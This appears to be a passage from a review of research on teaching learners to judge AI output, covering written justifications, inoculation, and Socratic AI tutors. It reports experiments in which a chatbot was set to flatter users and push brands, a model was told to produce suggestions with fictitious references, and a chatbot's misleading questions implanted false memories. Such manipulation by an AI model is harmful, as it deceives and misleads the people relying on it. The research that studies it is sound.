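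Telling people to be fair gives them a goal but no procedure, and most people think they are being fair already. The question "What would you say if you disagreed?" gives them something specific to do. General instructions can still help. In a test by Bo and colleagues, a one-sentence reminder to verify helped people with LSAT questions.

Lord and colleagues induced the strategy in some people with explicit instructions, and in others with materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. So the benefit may come from having the other side in mind, however people are prompted to consider it. Their result supports exposing learners to objections, but it doesn't show that learners have to produce the objections themselves.

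In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported that they gave experts a starting value, or anchor, and had them list arguments against it, which made the experts' own estimates less dependent on the anchor. Their preferred explanation is that people given an anchor recall knowledge that fits it, and that listing reasons against it helps them recall knowledge that doesn't. The experts had such contrary knowledge to recall, but a student in the second week of a statistics course may have none.

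The case for writing rather than reading rests more on *self-explanation*, a teaching technique in which learners put their own reasoning into words. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) cites research, including a 2018 meta-analysis, on how the technique helps learners monitor their understanding, find gaps in it and connect new material to what they know. A student who starts writing "this test suits my data because" may discover that she can't finish the sentence. Reading someone else's objection would not expose that gap, because she could agree with it without explaining her own choice.

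### Writing a refutation or reading one

Research on *inoculation* has directly compared writing refutations with reading them. Like a vaccine, inoculation exposes people to a weakened attack on a belief, or to a manipulation technique, usually with a refutation, so that they resist the full-strength version later. In experiments in the 1960s, reading a prepared refutation generally protected people better than writing their own. People had rarely heard anyone challenge the beliefs in these experiments, so they had little practice in defending them and little to write.

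That finding gives designers a reason to doubt that more effort always teaches more. It is only weak evidence about tutoring, however, because the experiments measured how firmly people held a belief, and inoculating someone against a good argument makes them more resistant to it without improving their judgement.

More recent work has the same difficulty. In the game *Bad News*, players act as producers of misinformation, and afterwards they rate tweets that use common misinformation techniques as less reliable. The lower ratings are welcome, but without ratings for honest tweets, they could mean that players became more suspicious of tweets in general.

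In five studies reported in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024), 7,286 people judged headlines based on real true and false news, some of them written to manipulate the reader's emotions. A video about emotional manipulation made people better at spotting it, but not at telling true headlines from false ones. Spotting the tactic doesn't settle whether a claim is true, because true stories can also be told manipulatively and false ones neutrally. When the researchers paired the video with a prompt to think about accuracy, people did get better at telling true from false, because they believed more of the true headlines.

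A learner could make the same mistake with AI arguments by learning to spot confident phrasing or missing citations and rejecting any argument with either one. The lesson also has to teach the learner to judge whether the argument works.

Other results on inoculation are mixed. Earlier findings that inoculation can make people readier to call any statement false prompted exploratory analyses in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*. In these analyses, an inoculation focused on accuracy slightly improved people's judgement of false statements that favoured delaying climate action, but made no difference to their judgement of true statements or of false ones on the other side. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled eight studies and found a small improvement (d =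 0.18, about a fifth of a standard deviation) in how well people's willingness to share news tracked whether it was real. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which inoculation improved discernment without making people distrust everything.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot sometimes flattered them, pushed a brand or used other manipulative tactics. A second program watched the conversation. Depending on the group, it either briefed people on the tactics beforehand or warned them as each one occurred. In half of these groups, people also had to write a response.

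With no help, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to respond in writing, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other figures. Briefing people beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance, whether or not they also had to write. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but there was no sign that writing added anything to a warning.

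Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found that spotting and judging don't always go together. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the warnings that changed what people did had no detectable effect on how many messages they flagged.

### Eight suggestions, four of them flawed

Tao and colleagues ran the clearest test of written reasons, in a university data science course in the United States. Students spent up to 20 minutes writing a short proposal for using educational data to settle a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1 then produced eight suggestions for each student's draft. Two dealt with theory, two with data, two with analysis and two with the writing, and in each pair one suggestion was sound and the other deliberately flawed:

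- The flawed theory suggestion offered an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references.
- The flawed data suggestion recommended an irrelevant data source.
- The flawed analysis suggestion drew a conclusion that would not follow from the results.
- The flawed writing suggestion put the hypothesis after a long stretch of background, which is the wrong structure for a short proposal.

The researchers checked 152 of the suggestions by hand, and 147 were as intended. All students saw their eight suggestions at once, with a standard note that AI can make mistakes. One group of 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason each time. The values below for d′ (discrimination) and *c* (readiness to accept) are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

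| | Click only | Written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| d′ | 0.49 | 1.31 |
| *c* | −0.63 | −0.43 |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median decision time, accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median decision time, everyone else | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Overreliance fell by 24 percentage points and underreliance did not rise. Acceptance fell significantly for each of the four flawed suggestions, so the result doesn't depend on one easy item. In the researchers' statistical model, having to write a reason cut the odds of accepting a flawed suggestion by about 73%. The odds of accepting a sound suggestion rose slightly, but that could be chance. A teacher would want this pattern, which the forcing designs in the meal experiment did not clearly produce.

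A third group, of 62 students, chose between accepting all the suggestions, rejecting all of them or accepting some. A software fault spoiled the later steps for this group, but the first choice was valid. 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of the students who had to click on each suggestion separately, so requiring separate clicks made almost no difference to how many students accepted everything.

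### What the averages hide

The d′ values of 0.49 and 1.31 treat each group as if it were one person, but the students differed a great deal in how readily they accepted suggestions. In the model by Tao and colleagues, the variance between students is 1.65 on the log-odds scale. In the click-only group, this means that a student one standard deviation more lenient than average would accept about 90% of flawed suggestions, and a student one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 40%.

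Pooling answers from lenient and strict students makes the group look less discerning than its members are. Suppose two students each have a d′ of 1.5, but one accepts 96% of sound suggestions and 60% of flawed ones, while the other accepts 40% and 4%. Their average rates are 68% and 32%, which give a d′ of only 0.94. The model's coefficients imply a d′ of about 0.6 for a student of average leniency who only clicked and about 1.6 for one who wrote reasons. Both are higher than the pooled figures, and the gap between them is slightly wider than the pooled gap.

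The averages also include students who accepted all eight suggestions and so made no distinction between good and bad ones. Without them, the click-only group accepted about 73% of sound suggestions and 49% of flawed ones (d′ ≈ 0.6), and the writing group accepted about 83% and 30% (d′ ≈ 1.5). Requiring written reasons therefore did more than reduce the number of students who accepted everything, although this comparison is only descriptive, because the requirement may also have changed which students those were.

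These data are too few to give a reliable d′ for an individual student, because each student had only four sound and four flawed suggestions, and one changed answer moves the hit rate or false-alarm rate by 25 percentage points.

### What the students wrote

The decision times suggest how much thought went into the reasons. Students who wrote reasons but still accepted every suggestion took a median of 123 seconds, or about 15 seconds per suggestion, including typing. The more selective students in the other group took as long without typing anything, while the selective students who wrote reasons took about 37 seconds per suggestion.

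Many students wrote little more than "worth adding", which can be written in fifteen seconds. When they accepted a flawed suggestion, the most common reason they gave was vague approval. Others applied a rule of thumb, such as "extra evidence is always good", without asking whether this evidence was real or relevant. Some repeated the AI's own claims about its suggestion, such as that the new structure would improve the flow.

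Students gave better reasons for rejecting flawed suggestions, but the quality varied. Those who rejected the invalid conclusion mostly identified the logical mistake. For the irrelevant data source and the unsuitable structure, many wrote only that the change was unnecessary, and some pasted the same phrase for every flawed suggestion. Students who wrote short reasons may still have thought carefully, but a teacher can't assess their thinking from what they wrote.

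Students did worst at explaining what was wrong with the invented theory. Most commonly, they rejected the theory because it contradicted their position or was irrelevant to it. Twenty-four students gave this reason, and 18 of them gave no other. Only 14 mentioned that the theory or its references might be false. Some of those 14 had tried to find the source, some knew enough about learning to see that the claim was wrong, and some were unsure and held back from accepting it.

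One student asked why anybody would include evidence against their own side. That student reached the right verdict, but by a rule that would be harmful almost anywhere else. If the student applied it to a sound counterargument, they would reject the material that a course in criticism is meant to teach.

The experiment can't show why writing helped. Writing takes longer than clicking, and asking students for a reason hints that some suggestions deserve doubt. Tao and colleagues point out that a hint alone should have made students reject more sound suggestions as well as more flawed ones, which did not happen. The extra time could still explain the benefit, and a group that spent as long writing about something else would have tested this. The experiment also used flawed suggestions half the time, far more often than a current model would produce them by accident, so a student in ordinary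 use might write forty routine approvals before meeting an error. The exercise was a single ungraded session and did not include an unaided test.

The benefit may also depend on what students already know. If the students who catch a fabricated theory are those who already know the literature, requiring reasons will mostly help the well prepared. Tao and colleagues could not check this because the data were anonymous and they had no earlier measure of what each student knew.

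The classroom result is still hard to reconcile with the chatbot experiment, where writing a response had no detectable added effect. People in that experiment had already received a warning, so they had a reason to doubt before they wrote anything. In the classroom, the only prompt was the requirement to give a reason. The students were also judging advice about their own work, which gave them something to check it against.

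Some instructors in Australia already require a "decision log", without waiting for evidence on whether it helps. Students write 50 to 75 words justifying what they did with each piece of AI output. This requires more than a brief reason such as "worth adding", but a longer minimum could also lead students to write more padding.

### Finding the hidden assumption

A tutor can tell learners what to examine rather than asking for any reason at all. Ghosh and colleagues did this in their experiment with AI-written plans. In the assumptions exercise, participants had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. In the "what if" exercise, they had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. Other groups did both exercises or neither.

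Each participant completed five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a city council meeting. Three of the five plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the AI's work was before and after their exercise, then wrote feedback. The researchers counted participants as overreliant if, in their feedback, they accepted work that contained an error.

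The group that looked for assumptions had the lowest overreliance, and the "what if" group had the highest. The difference between them was small, but it was the only statistically significant one (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). The experiment is therefore good evidence that looking for assumptions leads to less overreliance than asking "what if" on tasks like these. Neither exercise differed reliably from having no exercise, only a button marked "Proceed". The assumptions exercise may have helped a little and the "what if" exercise may have hurt a little.

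An additional analysis in the paper's appendix adjusts for differences between people and tasks. It gives the assumptions group the lowest accuracy, at 33%, against 52% with no exercise and 58% with "what if". As printed, this contradicts the main result. The two would agree if the researchers had accidentally coded right answers as wrong ones. One sign that they did is that the adjusted model shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, whereas the raw results show them doing worse. Until someone settles the point, the adjusted figures can't be used as evidence either way.

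People found looking for assumptions the least demanding exercise, though only its difference from doing both was significant. It may have been easier because the software offered multiple-choice answers, written by GPT-4o, which participants could tick instead of typing their own. They may often have recognised an assumption in the list rather than found it themselves. A tutor meant to teach learners to find assumptions without help would eventually have to remove the list.

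People rated the two exercises together as more helpful for giving feedback than either one alone. Ghosh and colleagues also report a preference for "what if", but this is less certain because the ratings for the two single exercises did not differ significantly. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both, six preferred looking for assumptions and four preferred "what if".

One participant who was interviewed had skimmed the AI's draft and felt vaguely uneasy about it, but did not know how to begin checking it. When asked for an assumption, this person went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information the task had not supplied. Several others said that "what if" made them think harder, but one of them found that it interrupted a line of thought.

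### A whole counterargument

Learners can also write an extended reply to an AI's argument. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*, Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues (2026) assigned this to 36 master's students on a text mining course in Sweden. Each student chose one of four statements, such as "Statistically non-significant results indicate 'no difference'", and had a chatbot write an argument for it. The student then had six days to write a counterargument of at least 300 words, with academic references and without AI help. The teacher excluded one submission, whose author admitted to using AI.

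The teacher and two fellow students scored the remaining 35 on focus, logic, content, style, correctness and references, each from 1 to 5. The teacher's averages were 4.9 for focus, 4.3 for logic and 4.1 for correctness. Students at this level can write a competent reply to an AI's argument.

Adewumi and colleagues' study does not support their conclusion that the exercise promotes critical thinking. They base it on the logic in the students' counterarguments, but they did not test the students beforehand and had no comparison group, so the students may have been just as logical before the course began. Everyone was also told to argue against the AI, so we can't tell whether they would have accepted a sound argument. Some of the statements were easy to attack because a single word revealed the weak point. One was that natural selection *singularly* governs the fate of mutations, and another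 was that pedagogy relates *only* to methods of teaching.

### What makes an objection good

*Critical Thinking with Generative AI (2026)* describes a one-semester pilot in which students mostly used a language model to confirm what they thought and rarely challenged it. The paper recommends marking schemes that reward students for visibly disagreeing with the model or extending what it offers. The concern is reasonable, but if disagreement earns marks regardless of its merit, students will learn that objecting is the safe choice. They will object more often without getting better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

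A better scheme would reward objections that could change a careful reader's mind. An objection should name the premise or step of reasoning it attacks, in terms that the argument's author would recognise, and say why that premise may be false or that step may fail. The conclusion should also be weaker if the objection is right. Pointing out a misspelt name would not qualify, because the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

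The themes that Tao and colleagues found in their students' reasons could be the basis for a simple scale for marking objections to an argument, such as the earlier one that building libraries would reduce crime because towns with more libraries have less crime.

| Score | What the learner does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives a verdict without a reason | "Not convincing." |
| 1 | Gives a reason that would fit almost any argument | "It needs more evidence." |
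| 2 | Names the premise or step but not what is wrong with it | "It assumes that the libraries cause the low crime." |
| 3 | Names the premise or step and explains how it could fail | "Richer towns may have more libraries and less crime, so a new library might change nothing." |

"Correlation is not causation" falls between 1 and 2. It is the right rule for this argument, but a student can recite it in response to any sentence that mentions two variables. Asking the student what else might explain the pattern would show whether they understand the rule.

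The scale needs a check that the AI's argument makes the claim the learner is attacking. The teacher in Adewumi and colleagues' course noticed that one essay's criticism of the phrase "too little" had no basis in the AI's text, but still gave the essay 5 for focus and 4 for logic. Having learners quote the sentence they are attacking would prevent most such cases and make marking quicker.

Verdicts and reasons should be scored separately. In Tao and colleagues' data, a student who rejects the invented theory because it supports the wrong side counts the same as one who looked up the journal and could not find it. If only students who noticed a possible factual error count as successes, 14 of the 64 in the writing group caught the invented theory and 22 caught the invalid conclusion. These results look much worse than the acceptance rates, but they are closer to what a teacher wants to know.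 They may be slightly too low, because some students could have seen the fault without writing it down.

The exercises must also include sound arguments, and the marking must give full credit for accepting them. One way to do this is to ask learners for the strongest objection they can find, and then ask whether it succeeds. For a well-run drug trial, a student might write that the patients who took the drug could have been healthier to begin with, and then answer that random assignment makes this unlikely. The student would earn a 3 and accept the argument, having practised looking for faults without having to pretend that there is one. None of the experiments above tested this version.

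Marking takes time, but handing it to an AI means relying on AI judgements that also need checking. Adewumi and colleagues also had six language models score the counterarguments, and all six agreed with the teacher less than the student reviewers did. According to the comments ChatGPT 5.2 Instant produced, it scored content by counting words, scored references by looking for years and links, and gave neutral values where judgement was needed. Its average logic score was exactly 4, both overall and in each of the two largest topic groups, which is consistent with giving every essay the same mark.

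Newer models may well mark better, but a teacher can easily test any of them with two objections. The first is 400 words long and has four references but disputes nothing in the argument, while the second identifies the faulty step in 20 words. If the model scores the first one higher, students would learn from its marking to write padding.

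## Asking questions instead of giving answers

Students who have to write objections often don't know where to look, so they write "worth adding" and move on. A question can direct them to one step of an argument without telling them what is wrong with it. An AI can turn its explanation into a single question, which the learner considers before giving a verdict, or it can hold a conversation, asking questions until the learner has found and corrected the mistake. Only the conversation counts as Socratic tutoring, and most of the evidence on such conversations comes from mathematics.

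### An explanation turned into a question

Fischer and colleagues illustrate the single question with a diagnosis. An AI might explain that a patient has the flu because they have a headache. It could instead ask whether having a headache implies having the flu. Both versions contain the same information, but the question leaves readers to notice for themselves that headaches have many other causes.

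*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea by asking 204 people to judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. (MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, gives the number as 210.) The experiment compared no feedback, an ordinary AI explanation, and the same kind of explanation phrased as a question. The AI's assessments were always correct.

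Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* reproduces one of the items, a statement that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, on the grounds that Britain ended up repealing its 2010 Equality Bill. The AI asked whether the failure of one bill in Britain means no other government action could succeed. That is a good question about the inference, but it doesn't prompt anyone to check the premise, which is false. The bill became the Equality Act 2010, and Parliament has not repealed it.

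People recognised flawed statements significantly better with the questions than with no feedback, and also better than with the explanations, even though the explanations were always correct. Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you* gives figures for one statement, that violent video games cause aggression because one player had stabbed another after losing a game. Half of the participants judged it logically correct. When the AI asked whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays will be aggressive, 70% spotted the overgeneralisation. These figures come from a magazine summary and cover only one statement, so they illustrate the effect but don't show its average size.

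According to the MIT Media Lab, the questions also made people keener to check the information against other sources before making up their minds. Such checking would have helped with the Equality Bill.

But Danry and colleagues report the improvement for flawed statements, and people could get better at spotting those just by becoming more wary. In everyday speech, "Does it follow that...?" often implies that it doesn't, so people may have learned only to treat the question as a sign of a flaw. A tutor would therefore also need to ask the question, in the same words, about arguments whose conclusions do follow.

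### Five kinds of question

A tutor could ask other questions besides "Does it follow?" Fischer and colleagues set out several types, taken from a scheme Paul devised to help teachers question their classes. The right-hand column below applies each type to the earlier argument about libraries and crime.

| Type | Typical opening | Applied to the library argument |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | "What do you mean by...?" | What do you mean by "more libraries": more in total, or more per resident? |
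| Assumptions | "Why do you assume...?" | Why do you assume that the libraries cause the low crime? |
| Reasons | "How do you know that...?" | How do you know that people in these towns don't just report fewer crimes? |
| Implications | "If..., what is likely to happen?" | If a poor town built three libraries, what is likely to happen to its crime rate? |
| Alternatives | "What else should we consider?" | What else might differ between towns with many libraries and towns with few? |

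The questions differ in how much of the answer they reveal. The question about alternatives leads the learner most of the way to the objection about richer towns. With the clarifying question, the learner has to do nearly all the work and may spend ten minutes on library statistics without reaching the main problem.

Fischer and colleagues also suggest a way to generate such questions automatically. Designers of explainable AI often begin with a question a user might have, such as why the system made a prediction, and choose an explanation that answers it. The system can instead begin with an explanation and turn it into a question for the user. If the explanation is that the system gave most weight to the patient's age, the system can ask the doctor whether age is relevant in this case.

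They briefly discussed their scheme with two medical and three educational researchers but did not test whether any of the questions improve decisions. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, looking for assumptions led to less overreliance than asking "what if", which is a small piece of evidence that the type of question matters.

### A dialogue after every mistake

A single question can't respond to what the learner makes of it. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho tested a tutor that can. They recruited 400 American adults who had just failed to write a simple equation about fencing. For example, if a farmer has 200 feet of fence for three sides of a rectangle, and a river forms the fourth, the equation is x + 2y = 200. Participants then practised on three related problems, and one group of 99 worked with a Socratic tutor, which ran on the language model Gemini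 3.5 Flash. Each problem went like this:

1. The learner sketches the fence and types an equation.
2. A conventional program, not the language model, checks the equation.
3. If the equation is wrong, the tutor asks a question about a smaller part of the problem.
4. The learner replies with a new equation or a question, and the cycle repeats.
5. If the learner still has no correct equation after six replies from the tutor, the tutor gives the answer and explains it.

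The tutor had the correct equation and a ready-made explanation from the start, with instructions to withhold them.

One problem described a dog daycare with 500 feet of fencing around a rectangular yard and a 10-foot gate that needed no fencing. The right equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, but one participant wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant correctly answered 2x + 2y. The tutor then asked how the gate changed the amount of fencing, and the participant removed a whole side, repeating the original mistake. Finally, the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it, and how to write that side's length after subtracting just the opening. The participant then wrote the right equation.

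That last question supplied much of the reasoning, because it specified what to subtract and from where. The participant still had to connect the steps, which readers of a finished explanation don't have to do.

### What the dialogue improved

The other participants saw the correct equation after each attempt. One group saw only this, a second also read a standard explanation, and a third read the standard explanation plus a few sentences the language model wrote about their error. Everyone then took a test without help.

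| | Answer only | Standard explanation | Explanation of own error added | Socratic tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the practised skills | 41% | 48% | 42% | 54% |
| Score on a related skill, not practised | 66% | 64% | 60% | 66% |
| Score on a question combining several skills | 46% | 41% | 36% | 42% |
| Minutes of practice | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| Found practice frustrating (1–6) | 3.13 | 3.23 | 3.05 | 2.53 |
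| Felt well prepared for the test (1–6) | 3.80 | 3.85 | 4.14 | 4.67 |

On the practised skills, the Socratic group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the average of the two explanation groups. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The Socratic group scored only 6 points higher than the group that read the standard explanation alone, because the group that also read about its own errors did worse and lowered the average. The researchers had predicted no benefit, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation, but a result this close to the significance threshold needs to be replicated.

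The advantage did not extend to the other two questions. On the one that combined several skills, people who had seen only the answers had the highest average, though the differences could easily be due to chance. The Socratic group also practised for almost twice as long. Another six minutes of ordinary problems might have helped the other groups just as much, but the experiment did not test this.

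Asher and colleagues expected people to find the Socratic dialogue more demanding, but the group that used it reported less effort and emotional strain, less frustration and more interest. The reduction in effort and strain was largest among people who had scored lowest beforehand. This suggests that learners do not always dislike designs that make them think.

The tutor probably got good ratings partly because it usually led people to the answer, as it did after 131 of 206 errors (64%). People who corrected more of their errors were less frustrated and scored higher, but this is only a correlation, since more able participants would also have corrected more. The tutor was also instructed to be warm and encouraging, and a friendly tone may account for some of the good ratings.

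Participants felt more prepared than the explanation groups by 0.52 standard deviations, about twice their advantage in scores on the practised skills. They were rating their preparation for questions about these equations in general, but they did no better than the other groups on two kinds of question. A good conversation may leave learners somewhat more confident than their results justify.

The participants learned to set up equations, but nobody asked them to decide whether the tutor was right, so none of this measures overreliance. Someone could learn a lot of algebra this way and still accept a wrong answer from the tutor.

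### When students can ignore the tutor

Adults in a paid online session had good reason to keep answering, but *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that schoolchildren have other options. In this two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, some students used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during daily remedial mathematics sessions. The researchers had set Khanmigo to coach students rather than give them answers.

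Although 96% of the students used Khanmigo at some point, half of them wrote to it on no more than about one in three of the days they practised. The median student used it in just 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. According to Chalkbeat, many students sent off-topic messages or tried to get Khanmigo to give them the answers.

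Oreopoulos and Low report that mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, which is about what Khan Academy practice achieves without AI. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the site's founder, Sal Khan, points instead to a secondary analysis of students who were below grade level, which estimated a gain of 0.14 standard deviations from a full year of active participation. That estimate is useful to a school that can get its students to take part, but it covers the practice site and the tutor together, so it can't show what the tutor's questions contributed.

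So few students answered any Socratic questions that the trial is a poor test of whether such questions work, though it is a good test of what happens when a tutor waits for students to ask for help. The fence tutor opened a conversation after every error, and its participants, unlike those in the other groups, could not go straight on to the next problem. In a companion experiment reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built the AI into exercises that students had to master before moving on. The gains on a delayed test were only marginally significant and again came mainly from material that students had practised.

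Withholding answers doesn't guarantee learning, even when students do use the tutor. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found that a hint-giving GPT-4 tutor avoided the harm that an ordinary chatbot did but brought no gain over practice without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the hint-giving tutor was very effective. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students with this tutor scored 127% higher in practice than students without AI, and those with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher. On the exam, which everyone took without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had it.

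### A tutor with a human supervisor

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and the learning platform Eedi, 2025) reports a more favourable result from a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, Eedi either showed a pre-written hint or started a chat. In some chats, a human tutor wrote the messages. In others, Google's teaching model LearnLM drafted Socratic questions, and a human tutor approved or changed each draft before the pupil saw it.

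| Correct answers | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Either kind of conversation had a large advantage over a hint on the question the pupil had just discussed, but a much smaller one on the next topic. For LearnLM, the advantage fell from about 28 points to 10, which is still a clear benefit and better evidence of learning beyond the practised question than the fence experiment produced. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

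These figures describe a model and a teacher working together. The supervisors approved about three-quarters of the model's drafts with little or no change. When they stepped in, the most common reason (44.3% of edits) was pacing, because the questions went on longer than the pupil could tolerate. One supervisor described pupils who had found the right answer and wanted to leave, while the model was proposing to ask more about how they had got it.

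In a lesson on judging arguments, "Why do you think so?" may be the most important question a tutor can ask, although in mathematics it is often sensible to let a pupil move on after a correct answer. Some of the students who rejected the invented theory in the data science course did so because it didn't support their side. A tutor that checked only whether their verdict was right would have congratulated them without finding out their reason.

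LearnLM's task was also unusually easy, as its developers acknowledge, because the platform supplied the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. The developers say the trial provides limited evidence for subjects such as history and literature, which involve more interpretation and argument. An argument about libraries and crime can be flawed in several ways, and a learner's mistaken view of it rarely matches a known misconception.

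### Whether beginners need to be told

Many educational psychologists would object that beginners should not have to discover what a teacher could tell them. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argued in 2006 that teaching with minimal guidance does not work. A beginner can keep only a few unfamiliar things in mind at once, and someone who couldn't answer the original question may not be able to answer the tutor's further questions either. Partly because of this risk, Asher and colleagues predicted that their tutor would bring no benefit.

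Their results count against the objection in its simplest form. All 400 participants had failed the opening problem, earning on average only 15% of the marks. Yet reading an explanation did not reliably help them more than seeing the bare answer, while working through questions did help with the practised skills. There was no sign in the test results that the dialogue worked worse for people with the lowest starting scores.

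But this tutor gave learners a lot of guidance. It broke the problem into pieces, confirmed each correct piece, displayed a diagram when the learner seemed to need one, and supplied the answer as a last resort. People in the explanation groups read one explanation per problem and moved on without trying again. The experiment did not test a proper course of direct instruction, which would include worked examples and repeated practice. The result supports breaking a problem into manageable questions, but it provides little evidence about leaving beginners to find their own way.

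The dialogue also failed to produce a correct equation after 75 of the 206 errors, even with six chances. All of those participants could presumably add up the sides of a rectangle. Asher and colleagues expect questions to do little for learners who are further behind, and these learners may first need to be taught the basics.

When a tutor is teaching someone to criticise an argument, whether to ask or explain depends on what the learner needs to know. Most adults can answer a question about what else differs between towns with many libraries and towns with few, because they know something about towns. Similarly, Danry and colleagues' participants didn't need a statistics course to see that one violent player doesn't represent all players. But a learner reading about a drug trial that lost a third of its patients may never have considered that the ones who left may have been the ones who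 felt worse. Explaining that idea in two sentences and then asking whether it applies seems better than asking six questions that lead up to it, although none of these studies compared the two approaches.

### Questioning a writer about an essay

Hugenroth, Danry and Maes (2026) built Critical Inker, a writing tool that uses Socratic dialogue to question people about the arguments in their essays. A language model first maps the essay's claims and the reasons for them. It then checks each link separately, testing whether the claim would follow if the reason were true. One version shows the writer the faulty links in red with an explanation. In the other, a chatbot asks about one faulty link at a time, for instance how a particular reason supports the claim. Once the writer has stated the problem, the chatbot leaves a comment in the text as a reminder to fix it.

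This tool is closer to the training that learners need than any of the mathematics tutors, because the writer has to say what is wrong with a specific inference. There is almost no evidence yet on whether it works. Seven people tried it, four with the chatbot and three with the red highlighting, and the researchers collected their comments but did not measure their reasoning. One person liked that the chatbot "let me think for myself". Another complained that it had asked a question the essay answered in its next sentences.

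That complaint points to a problem with the design. The fence tutor had the right equation, but nobody can give Critical Inker a list of the real flaws in a newly written essay, so it relies on its own check. That check was right about 87 of 100 sentence pairs from a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. If it were equally accurate on essays and its errors were independent, an essay with ten inferences would have about a 75% chance of at least one wrong verdict. GPT-4.1 scored 93%, which would lower that chance to about 52%, and stronger models should do better.

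A wrong verdict here can lead the chatbot to plan a conversation about a flaw that doesn't exist. It has instructions not to tell the writer what flaw it has detected, and it records progress only when the writer identifies the problem. Writers with a good inference may therefore keep looking until they find something to call a flaw. With the red highlighting, they could at least read the AI's objection and disagree with it.

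### How a question can lead

A leading question contains part of its own answer. "What makes this sample too small?" presupposes that the sample is too small, so a learner who offers a reason has accepted the claim without judging it.

Suppose a pen and a notebook cost $2.20 together, the notebook costs $2 more than the pen, and a tutor has wrongly concluded that the pen costs 20 cents. Instead of explaining its answer, the tutor reminds the learner of the $2 difference and asks how much of the $2.20 is left after setting that $2 aside. The learner correctly says 20 cents. The tutor then asks how much that leaves for the pen, and the learner says 20 cents again, which is wrong. The learner did the subtraction and gave the price, while the tutor made no claim that anyone could check. A better second question would have been what the remaining 20 cents has to pay for. The learner might then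 have noticed that it must cover the pen and the rest of the notebook's price.

A chatbot's questions can give people false memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime and then had some of them answer questions from a chatbot, five of which were misleading. People who talked to a chatbot running on a large language model formed more than three times as many false memories, measured immediately afterwards, as people in the control condition. Evaluating an argument is different from remembering a crime, and learners can reread an argument that is on the screen. But the witnesses were misled even though they had just seen the evidence for themselves.

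Learners have less protection against a leading question than against a wrong explanation. An explanation is visibly the AI's claim, so a warning that AI makes mistakes plainly applies to it. After a series of questions, learners put the conclusion and the reasons for it in their own words. The person who said that Critical Inker "let me think for myself" had probably done some real thinking, but the chatbot had classified certain inferences as faulty before the conversation began. This kind of influence is hard to notice because the learner does some of the thinking.

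The experiments on questioning don't show how often questions lead learners to accept a wrong answer. Danry and colleagues' AI was always correct, and the fence tutor and LearnLM both had the right answer, so following their questions was nearly always a good idea. A direct test would give a tutor the wrong verdict on some arguments. One group would read the verdict with reasons, another would answer leading questions towards it, and a third would answer open questions about the same steps. Comparing how many people in each group accepted the wrong verdict would show whether questions reduce overreliance or only hide it. The leading questions might be less harmful than they look, because each step gives the learner a chance to catch the mistake. Researchers could not run this test on the Socratic assistants that some philosophers have proposed for ethics without first agreeing on which verdicts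 were wrong.

Until someone runs it, designers can at least make disagreement possible. A tutor can ask the same questions about sound arguments as about flawed ones, and accept "I can't find anything wrong with it" as a final answer. It can also end by giving its own verdict and reasons, so that the learner has a claim to examine and dispute.

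## Having the AI argue the other side

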